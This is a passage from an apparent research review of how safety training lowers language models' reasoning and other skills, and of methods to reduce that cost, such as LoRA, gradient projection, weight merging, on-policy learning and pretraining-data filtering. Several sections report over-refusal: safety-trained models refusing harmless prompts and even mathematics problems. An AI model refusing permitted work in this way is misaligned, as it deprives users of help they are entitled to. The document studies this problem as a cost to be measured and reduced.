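$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

*B* has *r* columns and *A* has *r* rows, so the addition can use at most *r* directions. The constant *α* scales the addition. For a 5,000 by 5,000 weight matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 25 million numbers, while LoRA with *r* = 1 adjusts 10,000.

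Rank-1 LoRA made three DeepSeek reasoning models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, about as safe as full fine-tuning did and kept their reasoning scores close to the original. A few scores fell slightly, such as the 14B model's coding score. Changing only 16 of that model's 48 layers, in the middle of the network, was often enough.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman also explain the result with a simplified linear model. In it, the safety examples vary slightly in the directions that the old skill depends on, but the correct safety answers ignore this variation. Full fine-tuning therefore gradually erases the weights for the old skill, because they only add noise to the new task. With LoRA, the loss on the old task has an upper limit:

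$$\text{old-task loss}\le C\,\frac{\Delta}{\text{intrinsic dimension of the old skill}}+\text{a small term}$$

*C* is the loss of a model that has completely forgotten the old task, and *Δ* is the number of directions LoRA has beyond what the new task needs. If a skill is spread evenly over 100 directions, one surplus direction adds about 1% of *C* to the loss. The increase would be far larger for a simple skill that uses only a few directions. These estimates apply to training that continues until it can improve no further, which five passes through 1,000 examples may not achieve.

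The theory predicts that LoRA should protect simpler skills less well. Consistent with this, LoRA did not balance safety and instruction following well in a model that doesn't reason at length. However, this was only one small model, with 1.5 billion parameters.

LoRA does not always protect reasoning either. Lee and colleagues used it in all their experiments, applying it to different parts of the network with *r* at 32. DirectRefusal lowered Qwen3-4B's average reasoning score only from 74.5% to 74.3%, but lowered the score of DeepSeek's 8B model from 67.7% to 62.9%. Overwriting probably explains part of the damage, since the same examples do much less harm when training can change the weights less. But limiting those changes doesn't show what in the examples made them harmful.

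### Examples in a foreign style

Safety datasets for reasoning models often consist of text written by another model. Training on this text teaches that model's writing habits along with the content, and imitating its phrasing may disrupt the way the trained model reasons.

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having s1.1-7B, the model to be trained, rewrite the safety examples in its own words. It reworded each chain of thought and each answer separately. If a rewrite ran past 5,000 tokens (the fragments of text a model processes) or commented on the rewriting task, the team kept the original text. They then trained one copy of the model on the original examples and another on the rewritten ones, with the same settings.

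They used three datasets of about 1,000 examples each: DirectRefusal, STAR-1 and R1-ACT. STAR-1 contains long reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 that cites safety policies. R1-ACT trains the model to understand the request, judge whether it is harmful, and then either stop or answer. The reasoning score is the average of scores on GPQA, MATH500, grade-school mathematics and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The safety score is the average share of safe replies on three tests.

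| Training data | Reasoning: original text | Reasoning: rewritten | MATH500: original text | MATH500: rewritten | Safety: original text | Safety: rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (s1.1-7B) | 57.8% | – | 81.4% | – | 38.3% | – |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 10.2% | 65.6% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 54.3% | 64.4% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 20.0% | 59.0% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

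Rewriting recovered about three quarters of the loss from DirectRefusal and more than half of the loss from R1-ACT, with little or no reduction in safety. It recovered only a fifth of the loss from STAR-1, so most of that loss must have another cause, unless the rewriting left much of the foreign style in place.

When the team increased the number of original DirectRefusal examples from 100 to 600, accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. In another experiment, they kept the total at 600 and varied the share of rewritten examples. Accuracy was 29.0% with none rewritten and 66.4% with all rewritten.

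In both experiments, the models that lost the most accuracy also wrote MATH500 answers that differed most from the original model's. Xie and colleagues take this as evidence that the foreign style causes the loss. This evidence is weak, because a model that can no longer solve a problem will write a different answer whatever the cause. A better test would measure how unfamiliar the examples are to the model before training.

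Lee and colleagues measured how foreign safety examples were to a model using perplexity, which is higher when the model finds a text harder to predict. For Qwen3-1.7B, STAR-1 had a perplexity of 7.35, compared with 1.55 for safety examples the model had written itself. Yet training on STAR-1 barely changed the model's reasoning score, which went from 64.9% to 65.0%. Training on foreign text is therefore not enough to weaken reasoning, at least when LoRA limits how much the model changes.

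DirectRefusal repeats one thought a thousand times, and rewriting replaces it with varied sentences, such as "For safety, I must not answer this question." The benefit might come from this variety rather than from the change in style. Researchers could check by having an unrelated model do the rewriting, which would add variety without putting the text in the trained model's own style.

Lee and colleagues came close to this control when they swapped data between two models of similar size. They had each model write safety data under an instruction to refuse harmful prompts, then trained each on the other's data. Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning score fell 22.6 points after training on text by DeepSeek's 1.5B model, compared with half a point after training on its own. This is the strongest evidence that the source of the text matters. But the DeepSeek model was the weaker reasoner, averaging 53.8%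 against Qwen's 64.9%, and the data included its answers to harmless prompts, so Qwen may have learned to reason worse by imitating it.

### Learning to skip the reasoning

DirectRefusal trains the model on a thousand examples in which one sentence of thought is enough. The model might learn to think briefly about everything, including mathematics problems that it could still solve if it thought for longer.

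In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) trained four reasoning models on safe replies. Each training set had 1,000 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones, with full answers to the harmless ones from DeepSeek-R1. Depending on the set, the replies to harmful requests contained long reasoning, short reasoning, a fixed checklist of harm categories, or no reasoning. The scores below are averages over MATH500, AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench, a competitive programming test.

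| Model | Before safety training | Long reasoning | Short reasoning | Checklist | No reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.4% | 58.9% | 59.7% | 57.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 47.2% | 41.9% | 42.8% | 45.3% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 80.0% | 76.6% | 77.0% | 79.0% | 66.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 73.5% | 73.4% | 75.3% | 74.8% | 54.4% |

The long-reasoning column uses the version of the data that made the models safest. Short reasoning reduced performance no more than long reasoning did, so brevity alone does not seem to cause the decline. Leaving out the reasoning greatly reduced performance in the two biggest models but had almost no effect on the smallest.

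Those losses affected some benchmarks but not others. Qwen3-14B fell from 63.9% to 25.9% on LiveCodeBench but kept its AIME score of 80.8%. The 32B model fell from 92.2% to 52.2% on MATH500, while its programming score rose slightly. This pattern looks more like the result of learning to skip reasoning on some kinds of question than of losing the ability to reason, which would probably lower every score. However, Zhang and colleagues' scores do not establish this directly.

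Some of the lost points may reflect over-refusal rather than weaker reasoning. Xie and colleagues found that models trained on DirectRefusal and STAR-1 relied heavily on stock refusal phrases from the training data, and they use this to explain why the models' MATH500 answers shared so few words with the original model's. If they are right, the models were refusing mathematics problems. DirectRefusal did make s1.1-7B refuse other harmless requests, and the share of XSTest's safe prompts that it did not refuse fell from 100% to 49.8%. Counting the refused mathematics problems would show how many of the lost points are due to over-refusal.

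This could also explain why DirectRefusal does so much more damage than Zhang and colleagues' short reasoning. DirectRefusal's examples are all harmful questions, so the model never sees a case where it should think and then answer. R1-ACT offers some support. The share of XSTest's safe prompts that the model did not refuse was 81.2% after training on the full version of R1-ACT, which includes 100 harmless examples, and 43.8% when Xie and colleagues trained on only ten of its harmful examples.

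Ten examples were enough to raise the average safety score from 38.3% to between 88% and 98%, depending on the dataset. The model could apparently already recognise most harmful requests and needed little training to start refusing them. Much of a 1,000-example dataset may therefore put other skills at risk without making the model much safer.

The three explanations fit together. Examples that are repetitive or in a style foreign to the model change the weights more, and full fine-tuning lets the change spread. One result is that the model refuses or answers too soon. The evidence is strongest that limiting the change helps and that examples without reasoning do harm. Style probably matters, but no experiment has cleanly separated its effect from those of variety and quality.

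### How far the measurements can be trusted

Repeating an experiment can change the result by more than many of the losses being studied. Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on 600 original DirectRefusal examples twice, and it scored 16.4% in the experiment on data quantity and 29.0% in the one on the share of rewritten examples. They also repeated Huang and colleagues' DirectRefusal experiment on s1.1-32B, with the same learning rate and number of passes. The GPQA score after training was again about 35%, but MATH500 fell to 74.4%, whereas Huang and colleagues saw it fall to 48.8%. Both teams found a large loss, but the drop in mathematics was more than twice as large in the earlier experiment.

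Test conditions can distort the scores too. Xie and colleagues limited the reasoning and answer to 5,000 tokens combined, which is short for a reasoning model. Before any safety training, s1.1-7B scored 28.7% on MMLU-Pro, half the 57.4% scored by the ordinary assistant Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One possible reason is that it ran out of tokens, and changes in such a score may partly reflect how often a model finishes within the limit. Xue and Mirzasoleiman, and separately Lee and colleagues, sampled eight answers to every reasoning question, which reduces the effect of random variation between answers but not between training runs.

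Nearly all of this research uses open models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, and larger models do not reliably lose less. In Lee and colleagues' tests of DirectRefusal on the Qwen3 family, the smallest model lost 4.3 points and the largest, with 8 billion parameters, gained 1.9. Among DeepSeek's models, the loss grew from 0.9 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 4.7 at 8 billion, though the 8B model is built on Llama rather than Qwen. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the examples without reasoning hurt the two largest models most.

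### Large models with mixed training

Huang and colleagues trained for safety in a separate last step, in which the model imitated example replies and did not practise mathematics. They warn that their results may not apply to reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own replies instead of unfamiliar text. When Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B with a safety reward, its average reasoning score rose slightly, from 45.0% to 45.7%, while the average of its harmful-reply and over-refusal rates fell from 48.2% to 37.0%. However, reinforcement learning can also reduce performance, and InstructGPT's scores on several language tests fell during it.

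DeepSeek combined reasoning and safety training in its 671-billion-parameter model. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes a final stage of 1,700 steps that rewarded correct answers in mathematics, programming and logic. DeepSeek added rewards for helpfulness and safety in the last 400 steps.

| Test | Before the final stage | Finished DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 78.1% | 79.8% |
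| MATH-500 | 95.4% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | 64.6% | 65.9% |
| MMLU | 91.0% | 90.8% |
| Chinese SimpleQA, short factual questions | 66.9% | 63.7% |

None of these drops is close to 30 points. But this comparison is between two stages of training, not between a safe model and an unrestricted one. Continued mathematics training may have hidden a loss, and DeepSeek-R1 might have scored even higher without the safety reward. The drop on Chinese SimpleQA could be due to refusals or poorer recall.

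*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1's MMLU score fell from 86.6% to 85.3% after further reinforcement learning on safety and reasoning together. The loss is small, but MMLU mostly tests knowledge, and smaller models often lost the most in mathematics or programming.

Developers of frontier models often mix safety and reasoning training, and these results make it unlikely that their models lose nearly as much reasoning accuracy as s1.1-32B did. The models could still lose a point or two, or more in a narrow field. To measure the loss, a developer would have to repeat the mixed training without the safety prompts and rewards, then test both models on the same long reasoning problems.

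## Training methods that preserve existing skills

If safety training weakens a model's other skills, developers can mix pretraining text back in, as the InstructGPT team did, or rewrite the safety examples in the model's own words. They can also block the part of each update that would disturb other skills, average the weights from before and after training, or train the model on its own replies. A recent method for reasoning models combines several of these ideas with rewards for answers that a program can check.

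### Removing the harmful part of each update

Training changes a model in small steps. At each step, the algorithm computes a gradient, a list of numbers, one per weight, each showing how much the training score would rise if that weight rose slightly. It then moves all the weights a short way in the direction of the gradient.

Suppose a small part of a network has two weights, 2 and 1, and computes 2*x*₁ + 1*x*₂ from two inputs. Algebra problems always produce equal inputs, such as (1, 1), which give an output of 3. A harmful prompt produces (1, 0), which gives 2. If the safety gradient is (3, 1), adding all of it to the weights would change the algebra output from 3 to 7. But the gradient is the sum of two parts:

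$$(3,1)=(2,2)+(1,-1)$$

Adding only (1, −1) makes the weights 3 and 0. The algebra output stays at 3, and the output for any other pair of equal inputs is also unchanged, while the output for the harmful prompt rises from 2 to 3. The null space of a set of inputs consists of the weight changes that leave their outputs unchanged. Projection keeps the part of the gradient in the null space and discards the rest. This slows safety training, since the full step would have raised the output for the harmful prompt by 3 instead of 1.

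Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, applied this idea to reinforcement learning. Their method, NSPO, first runs 1,000 samples of common-sense questions, mathematics and code through the model and records the inputs to each weight matrix *W* as the columns of a matrix *K*. Any change *Δ* that satisfies *ΔK* = 0 leaves the outputs for those inputs as they were:

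$$(W+\Delta)K=WK+\Delta K=WK$$

Ordinary inputs use nearly every direction at least a little, so the team treats the directions these inputs barely use as part of the null space. Training then uses GRPO, which compares several replies to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Llama Guard 4 supplies the safety reward, and NSPO projects each gradient into the null space before changing the weights. The team dropped the KL penalty because it pulls the model back towards its less safe starting point.

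Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 11,000 safety examples and compared it with versions trained by other methods, including Safe RLHF and BFPO, which also trains on general data.

| Version | Successful attacks on HarmBench | MMLU | MATH | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 13.8% | 71.7% | 74.8% | 24.1% |
| Safe RLHF | 32.3% | 70.8% | 44.6% | 21.8% |
| BFPO | 11.3% | 71.7% | 74.6% | 24.4% |
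| NSPO | 0.5% | 71.7% | 75.1% | 24.1% |

Safe RLHF made the model less safe as well as worse at mathematics, so it is a poor baseline. Plain GRPO is a fairer comparison. Without a KL penalty, GRPO made the model safe but greatly weakened its general skills. With the penalty, the model kept those skills but lost much of the safety. NSPO largely avoided both problems and added little overhead. A training step took 102 seconds, compared with 94 for GRPO without the penalty and 129 with it, and memory use rose by about 3 gigabytes.

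Some loss remains. Niu and colleagues report a largest drop of 2.67%, but their Llama 3 model lost 2.9 points on AlpacaEval, an instruction-following test. The method also protects only what the recorded samples cover. When the team increased the number of samples from 500 to 2,000, general scores rose and safety fell, because a larger sample leaves a smaller null space for safety training to use. Their main tests do not measure over-refusal.

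### Protecting a few directions instead

Orthogonal Gradient Projection, the method that Sun, Zhang and colleagues propose in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, protects average performance on a few small datasets instead of individual inputs. Every few steps, it computes one gradient for each dataset, such as one of helpful answers and one that tests truthfulness. After making these directions perpendicular to one another, it subtracts the safety gradient's component along each of them:

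$$\tilde g=g-\sum_j (g\cdot u_j)\,u_j$$

Here *g* is the safety gradient and each *u<sub>j</sub>* is a protected direction of length 1. In the two-weight example, the gradient for algebra lies along (1, 1), so this method would also keep only (1, −1). In a real model, the method constrains training far less than NSPO does, because it protects perhaps two directions among billions. The protection is also approximate, because a gradient describes the effect of a very small step and the protected directions become outdated as the weights change.

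The team trained the same Qwen model on 10,000 safety examples, first by fine-tuning and then by direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. They compared projection with several simpler remedies.

| Version | StrongReject (safety) | SimpleQA (short facts) | MMLU | IFEval (instructions) | AdvGLUE (altered text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
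| Starting model | 44.8 | 3.3 | 73.5 | 64.3 | 77.6 |
| Plain training | 95.5 | 0.5 | 72.1 | 51.9 | 66.9 |
| Merging with the starting model | 73.4 | 1.6 | 72.9 | 60.4 | 72.3 |
| LoRA | 100.0 | 0.0 | 64.8 | 29.4 | 63.2 |
| 10,000 general examples mixed in | 73.2 | 3.5 | 70.9 | 56.9 | 74.9 |
| Gradient projection | 97.1 | 3.0 | 70.6 | 64.0 | 72.4 |

Projection was the only remedy that restored almost all of the instruction following without reducing safety. But it recovered only about half of the loss on AdvGLUE, and it left the MMLU score lower than plain training did. On Llama 3.1, instruction following still fell by nearly 10 points. LoRA did badly, in line with Xue and Mirzasoleiman's prediction that it protects instruction following less well than reasoning.

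The average gain makes the benefit of projection look broader than it was. Sun, Zhang and colleagues report that projection raised the mean percentage change across ten tests from 33.98% to 42.74%, but SimpleQA alone accounts for 7.5 of those 8.8 points. The model answered 3.0% of SimpleQA questions correctly with projection and 0.5% without it, and averaging percentage changes gives heavy weight to small differences between very low scores. The team advises readers to look at the individual scores.

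The choice of reference data matters. In a separate experiment with DPO alone, the SimpleQA score was 3.2% when the team protected only the truthfulness direction and 1.9% when it protected only the helpfulness direction. When the directions were never updated, the score was 1.5%, no better than with plain training. About 200 samples per direction were enough. In a fine-tuning comparison, projection increased training time from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, while mixing in general data took 4 hours 5 minutes.

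### Averaging the weights from before and after

Merging needs no further training. If a weight was 0.20 before safety training and 0.30 afterwards, an equal mixture sets it to 0.25. The general formula is

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{before}}+\lambda\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

A developer chooses *λ* by testing several mixtures of the original and fine-tuned weights. A fine-tuned model usually stays close enough to its starting point for the weights in between to work, whereas averaging two unrelated networks would normally produce a network that performs badly.

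Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, tested merging on OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model. Using prompts from Bai and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness data, they repeatedly fine-tuned the model on the replies that a reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension got worse. Merging gave a better trade-off between reward and existing skills than nearly all the alternatives they tried, including stopping early, LoRA and penalties on changes to the weights. It also beat adding pretraining text to the training on two of three benchmarks, even when there was four times as much of that text as alignment data. The researchers suggest that the added text, about 0.01% of the pretraining data, was too small a sample to cover enough skills.

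They also found that layers responded differently to merging. Their improved version divides the network into several parts and gives each its own mixing ratio, chosen to maximise the reward while keeping the overall ratio fixed.

### Calibration and the cost of a good mixture

Accuracy is not the only thing that post-training can damage. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Researchers usually measure this by sorting answers into groups with similar confidence and averaging the gaps:

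$$\text{calibration error}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\left|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\right|$$

Here *n<sub>b</sub>* is the number of answers in group *b* and *N* is the total. A model that is 90% confident in every answer but right only 40% of the time has an error of 0.5.

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, compared base models with the finished assistants their developers released. Calibration got much worse in all seven pairs they tested on MMLU-Pro, although accuracy sometimes improved. On the science questions in GPQA, average confidence rose from about 40% to over 90%. They then merged the base and finished models in different proportions. These are the results for Google's Gemma 3 12B.

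| Share of finished model (*λ*) | MMLU-Pro accuracy | Calibration error on MMLU-Pro | IFEval | Hard problems from MATH | ToxiGen safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 42.4% | 0.02 | 19.4% | 16.3% | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.1% | 0.27 | 47.5% | 43.0% | 43.3 |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.43 | 76.2% | 55.1% | 58.2 |
| 1 (finished model) | 39.8% | 0.53 | 77.1% | 55.8% | 86.4 |

The equal mixture scored higher on MMLU-Pro than either the base model or the finished model, and had half the finished model's calibration error. But it followed instructions far less well, and its safety score on ToxiGen, which tests for hateful text, was almost the same as the base model's. Even a mixture with 90% of the finished model lost about two thirds of the safety gain.

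Hu and colleagues argue that merging adds no new risk because anyone can already download the base model. This is reasonable for open models, but it doesn't help a company whose own product has to be safe. They also state that no mixture was less safe than its base model, yet all nine mixtures of Qwen2.5-7B scored 1 to 2.5 points below their base model on ToxiGen. Those differences may be due to chance.

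These results compare base models with finished assistants, so they don't isolate the effect of safety training on calibration. The merging experiment by Sun, Zhang and colleagues is closer to a test of the safety tax, because the two merged models were both already assistants. Merging recovered 69% of the loss in instruction following but lost 44% of the safety gain on StrongReject. It takes the least compute of these methods, but it often undoes much of what the developer trained the model to do.

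### Learning from the model's own outputs

Several studies have found that reinforcement learning, which trains the model on its own replies, causes less forgetting (the loss of old skills during new training) than fine-tuning on fixed examples.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) explains this with a small network that learns to tell even digits from odd ones. When it sees an even digit, any even answer counts as correct. Suppose it sees a 4 and answers "4" 60% of the time, "8" 10% and "9" 30%. Reinforcement learning can remove the "9" and keep the other two answers in proportion, at about 86% and 14%. Training on fixed examples might instead lead it to answer "8" every time, which is just as correct but a far larger change. The KL divergence from the original answers is 0.36 with reinforcement learning and 2.30 with the fixed examples.

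In this small network, KL divergence on the new task closely predicted the loss of an older skill, whichever method the researchers used. When they built fixed examples that changed the network's answers as little as possible, fine-tuning on them caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 96% in the small network.

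*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin et al., 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning in models with up to 8 billion parameters and found large differences in how well they preserved existing skills. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU answers from a larger model raised its MMLU score by 11.1 points but lowered its average on other tasks by 38.5 points. Reinforcement learning with GRPO raised MMLU by 14.6 points and the average on other tasks by 0.2. Removing the KL penalty usually made little difference, so the advantage seems to come from training on the model's current outputs.

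Chen and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning caused little or no forgetting when the model wrote new examples before each pass through the data. Collecting the model's replies only once, before training, was not enough to prevent forgetting. Generating them before each pass is a useful compromise, because generating new replies at every step is slow.

Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. Chen and colleagues found that KL divergence did not always predict forgetting, and *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) describes a model that kept more of its old skills after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning, despite a larger KL divergence. The source of the fine-tuning examples also matters. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a Qwen model fine-tuned on text from a larger Qwen model did better on GPQA than the models trained with reinforcement learning,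 while a Gemma model trained on the same text forgot much more.

### Does this hold for safety training?

In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) trained DeepSeek's 7B reasoning model on the safety dataset STAR-1, once by supervised fine-tuning and once by reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning roughly preserved the model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition but lowered its score on the science benchmark GPQA. Reinforcement learning made the model safer and slightly raised its AIME score, although the test has only 30 problems, so the gain could be due to chance.

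In the experiment by Niu and colleagues, however, GRPO without a KL penalty caused a large loss of general skills. The reward is one plausible reason. Most of the studies that found little forgetting rewarded correct answers to questions or problems, which exercise skills similar to those in the tests. A safety classifier can give a refusal the maximum reward, so training may keep pushing the model towards refusing long after it has become safe. Reinforcement learning can also cause forgetting within a single subject. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026), models lost the ability to solve some of the mathematics problems they were training on, which offset part of their progress on others.

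In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) have the model answer a prompt, then give its reply to a frozen copy of the model with an extra instruction to be safe. Training moves the model's prediction at each token towards the copy's, instead of using a single reward for the whole reply. For harmless prompts, the copy gets an instruction to be helpful instead. The copy is useful only if the safety instruction changes its behavior, so the team wrote 30 candidate instructions and chose the one that most often turned an unsafe reply into a safe one.

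They found that the two sets of predictions differed most in the first ten tokens, where a reply usually starts to comply or refuse. Fine-tuning on complete examples also trains every later token, which may disturb other skills for little gain in safety. Their method improved the trade-off between safety and reasoning by up to 8.9 points compared with training on fixed examples that the model had written itself, with the largest gains in small models. *EOPSA* (2026) goes further and trains only on the tokens that matter for safety, after finding that about 8% of tokens carried 80% of the training signal.

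Fixed examples remain attractive because training on them takes less time. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B on examples that the model had written before training. This achieved better safety than GRPO, with similar reasoning performance, in about a seventh of the time.

### SAVeR² and rewards that a program can check

Sun, Liu and colleagues combined reinforcement learning, general practice and projection in SAVeR². The method has four parts:

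1. **A warm-up.** The team fine-tunes the model on 100 harmful prompts with replies from a stronger model. Each reply judges the request, explains what is wrong with it, refuses and suggests something safe.
2. **A choice of prompts.** The model answers each candidate prompt several times. The team discards prompts on which it nearly always succeeds, and picks mostly from those of medium difficulty, where its replies are more likely to earn different rewards.
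3. **Several rewards.** On harmful prompts, the model earns separate rewards for assessing the request, for keeping harmful content out of both its reasoning and its answer, for making the two agree, and for being useful. It also practises general problems, including mathematics with known answers and programs that the team can run and test.
4. **Projection.** The algorithm computes a safety gradient *g<sub>s</sub>* and a reasoning gradient *g<sub>r</sub>*, and changes the safety gradient only if the two conflict:

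$$\tilde g_s=g_s-\frac{\min(0,\;g_s\cdot g_r)}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r$$

If the safety gradient is (3, 1) and the reasoning gradient is (−1, 1), their dot product is −2, so they conflict. The formula changes the safety gradient to (2, 2), which is perpendicular to the reasoning gradient. If the dot product is positive, the safety step should also help reasoning, so the algorithm doesn't change it. Orthogonal Gradient Projection would remove the component along the reasoning gradient in both cases.

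The term "verifiable rewards" describes the mathematics and programming training better than the safety training. GPT-4o grades the safety replies using guidelines that another model wrote for each prompt, so GPT-4o's mistakes can distort training as a classifier's can.

On DeepSeek's 7B reasoning model, SAVeR² raised the average safety score from 44.0% to 92.8% and lowered the average on general tests from 65.5% to 64.8%. Despite this small average loss, the model's score on LiveCodeBench fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. GRPO with a single safety reward reached 78.7% on safety and 61.8% on general tests. Removing the projection from SAVeR² lowered the score on MATH-500 by 2.5 points and on LiveCodeBench by 1.2, so much of the protection probably comes from other parts of the method. The 1.5B and 14B models improved slightly on general tests, but their training included mathematics and programming,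 which could hide a loss.

Those 7B results come from a version that refused 47.7% of harmless prompts on three over-refusal tests, while the starting model refused 4.7%. When Sun, Liu and colleagues added harmless prompts to the training and rewarded the model for answering them, the rate fell to 22.3%, and safety on two of the tests fell from 99.0% to 96.1%. The remaining safety tax is therefore mostly over-refusal, which average scores on mathematics and programming tests do not measure.

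### What each method needs and what it loses

The losses below come from different models and tests, so they don't rank the methods.

| Method | What the developer must store | General data needed | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSPO | A projection matrix for each weight matrix | 1,000 samples, before training | Usually under 1 point; 2.9 on instructions for Llama 3 |
| Orthogonal Gradient Projection | A few gradients, each as large as the model | About 200 samples per direction, throughout training | Almost none on instructions for Qwen; nearly 10 points for Llama 3.1 |
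| Merging | Both sets of weights | None, except tests to choose the mixture | 3.9 points on instructions for Qwen, and 44% of the safety gain |
| Reinforcement learning on the model's own replies | A copy of the starting model, if there is a KL penalty | None | Near zero in some studies, large in the NSPO team's comparison |
| SAVeR² | A reasoning gradient at each step | Problems with checkable answers, and harmless prompts | 0.7 points on average for the 7B model, 6 on programming, and more over-refusal |

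Most of these experiments used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. Hu and colleagues tested models of up to 27 billion and found that merging raised accuracy more in the larger ones. The main exception is SAVeR², whose team trained the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 for 500 steps on 1,024 chips, but their main results for that model include only one general test, MMLU. Shenfeld and colleagues say the link between KL divergence and forgetting remains unknown at frontier scale.

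The papers also rarely test agents, which complete long tasks by using tools and acting on the results. The general tests in these papers are mostly short questions, mathematics problems and small programs. A loss too small to notice on those tests could matter much more over many steps. If an agent cannot recover from a mistake, it completes a 50-step task about 61% of the time when it gets each step right 99% of the time, but about 36% of the time when that rate is 98%.

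## Removing dangerous knowledge and teaching safety before fine-tuning

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning begin after a model has learned from its pretraining text, but developers can also change that text. They can remove dangerous material to limit what the model knows, and add material about good conduct, such as stories of AI systems that stay honest under pressure, to influence how it behaves. Both changes can reduce performance, because filtering can also remove useful science and added text can displace or disturb other learning.

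### How a filter finds dangerous text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to remove knowledge related to biological weapons by filtering pretraining data. Pretraining collections contain hundreds of millions of documents, too many to check with a compute-intensive model, so they used a lightweight check first and a better one only where needed. They measured this knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test with harmless questions on dual-use subjects, such as the genetics of viruses.

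The first check was a keyword search, which needed little compute. It used a list of 6,178 terms that a language model took from scientific papers on these subjects. The search flagged documents that contained at least two of the terms. The rest, about 92% of the pretraining documents, stayed in the collection without further review. On a labeled test set, the search caught 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were irrelevant.

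A small classifier then processed each flagged document in sections and estimated the probability that it contained dangerous knowledge. The pipeline removed documents whose probability was above a set threshold. A threshold of 0.5 removed 2% of the documents prepared for the last stage of training. The team mostly used a threshold of 0.0105, which removed 5%.

Such a low threshold lets little dangerous text through but also removes many harmless documents, including a report on oil prices during the Covid-19 pandemic, an encyclopedia entry on a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting code from copying. These mistakes probably do little harm, because other documents contain much the same information, but removing most of the text on a narrow scientific subject is more serious.

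### What the filters removed and what they cost

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific papers and worked questions, a stage often called midtraining. For the filtered models, the researchers repeated some of the text left after filtering so that every model trained on the same amount.

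The stricter filter dropped every document the keyword search flagged, or 8.4% of the web documents and 9.4% of the midtraining documents. The milder filter also used the classifier. Guessing would score 25% on either version of WMDP-Bio in the table.

| Filter on web text | Filter on midtraining text | WMDP-Bio, choices shown | WMDP-Bio, choices hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
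| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Keywords | Keywords | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Keywords | Keywords and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 56.2% |

The filtered models did little better than guessing when the answer choices were hidden. With the choices shown, the best filter removed about half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. Some of the remaining lead may come from skill at multiple-choice tests rather than knowledge of biology, although the team had already dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone.

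Filtering appears to have caused little or no loss on general benchmarks. The average score rose by 1.8 points with the best filter, but nearly all of that came from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where the score rose from 47.1% to 54.1%. Removing biology is unlikely to explain that gain, which probably reflects other differences between the training runs. Those differences could just as easily hide a loss of a point or two. MMLU scores fell by 0.1 to 1.8 points, depending on the filter.

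O'Brien and colleagues calculate that filtering added at most 0.83% to the number of arithmetic operations in training. The increase in chip time may be larger. Their complete filtering run occupied 80 H100s, Nvidia chips widely used for training, for about a day and a half, or 2,880 chip-hours. This is 18% of the 15,632 needed to train one model. A developer has to filter the text only once, however many models it trains on it.

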